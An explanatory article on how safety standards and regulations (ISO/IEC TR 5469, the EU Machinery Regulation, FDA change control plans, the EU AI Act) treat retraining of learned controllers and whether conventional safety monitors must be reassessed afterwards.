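In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety for all industries. As a technical report, it offers guidance and contains no requirements. They are developing its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification. According to *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), the report's scope includes the use of AI inside a safety function. The report also covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, as when a lidar monitor protects a car with a learned controller.

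The report classifies AI by its role. Usage level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making it act more often. The category therefore allows for a new controller changing the demands on a monitor. But developers who consider only how often the monitor has to act could overlook a change in the mix of hazards.

The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for Class I. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify the required properties and find methods to achieve them. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts other parts of the report to road vehicles but does not adopt these classes.

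From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation legally requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The same applies to machines with such a function built in. A factory robot with a learned person detector that stops its arm could need this assessment. A robot with a learned controller and a conventional light curtain (a row of beams that stops the arm when someone interrupts them) would not need it under this rule.

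Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way they intended. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A simple monitor can enforce this kind of limit, and retraining does not change the limit. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a model that developers retrain at their own site and then keep fixed in each machine.

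Under the regulation, a later change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also make further protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. If retraining raised a robot's accident rate by 36% and the owner could fix this by going back to the old model, the owner could argue that the change was not substantial because no new guard was necessary. The regulation sets no numerical residual-risk target for learned functions, though manufacturers still have to reduce risks under its general safety requirements.

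### How the US approves medical-device changes in advance

American rules for medical devices deal with repeated changes more directly. In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024, under the title *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

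A hypothetical insulin pump has a learned controller that predicts blood glucose and sets the dose. A separate monitor stops the insulin if glucose is falling dangerously. The manufacturer wants to retrain the controller once a year on data from more patients.

The plan begins with a *description of modifications*. For example, the manufacturer might plan to update the controller's parameters but keep the same sensor, patient group and purpose. The description also states whether every pump gets the same version or each adapts to its own patient. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the controller as new methods become available" would be too vague.

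The *modification protocol* comes next and explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four parts. For data management, the manufacturer explains how it will collect and label the data and keep test patients separate from training patients. For retraining, it states which parts of the model may change and what triggers an update. For performance evaluation, it sets the tests and the passing results before seeing the new version. For update procedures, it describes how the new software will reach patients, what it will tell users, and how it will watch for problems.

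The pass criteria for the pump might require that simulated patients spend no more time with dangerously low glucose than they do under the current version. If a new controller fails, the manufacturer must not release it under the plan. The manufacturer cannot relax the criteria afterwards, because a change that departs from the approved plan generally needs a new application.

The third component is the *impact assessment*. The manufacturer compares the device with and without each planned change, describes the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. If it plans several changes, it also has to consider how they affect one another and their combined effect. The guidance recommends assessing the effects on both the learned function and the rest of the device, including its other software and hardware.

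The FDA reviews all three components before authorising the device. The manufacturer then follows the protocol for each update and keeps records of the results. The agency sets no common residual-risk figure, so it judges the proposed pass criteria for each device and use.

For the pump, a good assessment would test each new controller together with the monitor. Suppose that in a set of simulations, the old controller would cause 100 dangerous falls in glucose without the monitor, and the monitor prevents 80 of them. The retrained controller would cause 60, but the monitor prevents 30. The new controller would pass a test that counts dangerous falls before the monitor acts, because these drop by 40%, but fail one that counts harm in the complete device, because unprevented falls rise from 20 to 30.

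The manufacturer must choose the second kind of protocol before it knows the result. This is an advantage over an impact analysis written after retraining, when people may already be eager to release the new version. But the plan is limited by the tests it includes, and if the manufacturer and the FDA both overlook the monitor at the start, that omission could affect every update the plan allows.

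### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must check that their systems meet the law's requirements (a *conformity assessment*) and repeat the check after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and affects the system's compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose.

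Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it reaches the market do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore specify in advance how it will retrain the model and what results the new version must achieve.

The FDA reviews a change plan itself before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, some providers need an outside body to carry out the assessment, depending on the product, but many others do it themselves. The Act also gives less detail about what a plan must contain, and does not require a separate impact assessment comparing each planned change with the existing system.

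After an unplanned retraining, the provider has to test the new version to find out whether the change affects compliance and therefore whether the law requires a new assessment. The change in parameters alone does not show this. If the tests cover only the model's accuracy and miss a decline in the monitor's performance, the provider may wrongly conclude that the change is not substantial.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to be acceptable, but it sets no numerical limit. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but does not specify how reliably they must work.

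These duties have not started yet. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act and to European aviation law. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the final law took effect on 27 July. The law postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

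Most of the EU AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The EU has to include them in its separate rules for those products, which is why EASA is drafting its own specifications. A company that retrains a driverless car's controller therefore cannot use Article 43(4) of the Act to determine whether it needs a new vehicle approval.

### Whether the monitor must be reassessed with each version

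No rule described here explicitly says that developers must measure a monitor's coverage again whenever they retrain the controller. Several contain a requirement that would include it if developers or assessors recognised the dependence:

| Document | Closest requirement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Confirm the AI system's safety requirements after integration into the larger system | Voluntary |
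| ISO 26262 | Analyse the effect of a change on safety | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Identify how the updated system and other systems depend on each other | Binding where countries apply it |
| FDA guidance | Assess the effect of planned changes on the device as a whole | Recommendation for a plan the FDA must approve |
| EU AI Act | Repeat the assessment after a substantial modification | Binding from the postponed dates |

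The most useful wording is in paragraph 7.1.1.5 of the UN regulation, which requires a process to identify "any interdependencies of the updated system with other systems". A controller and its monitor are clearly interdependent, so an approval authority could reasonably ask a manufacturer how it checked that interdependency after retraining. But the paragraph doesn't require a new coverage measurement. A manufacturer could just list the monitor and confirm that it still receives its data in the right format.

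Hawkins reports that the closest requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 is for developers to confirm that safety requirements are met "when the AI system is integrated into the encompassing system". This calls for a test with the rest of the vehicle, which could include the monitor. The test would reveal a loss of coverage if one of the safety requirements concerned accidents with the monitor active. If the only requirement were to find stop signs in 95% of frames, the retrained network could pass without anyone testing the monitor.

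The wording is general for a good reason. A rule that required a full coverage measurement after every change would waste effort on monitors that retraining cannot affect, such as a speed limiter on a delivery robot. It might also discourage developers from fixing a known danger quickly. But developers could avoid this extra work by proving that a monitor works with any controller, within stated assumptions. For other monitors, anyone who wants to reuse the old coverage figure could be required to show that it still holds. IEC 61508 is already similarly strict about evidence from past operation.

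Under the present rules, a careful assessor can reject a coverage figure from before retraining because it does not show that the monitor and the retrained controller are safe together, but a less careful assessor can accept it because the monitor's software has not changed.
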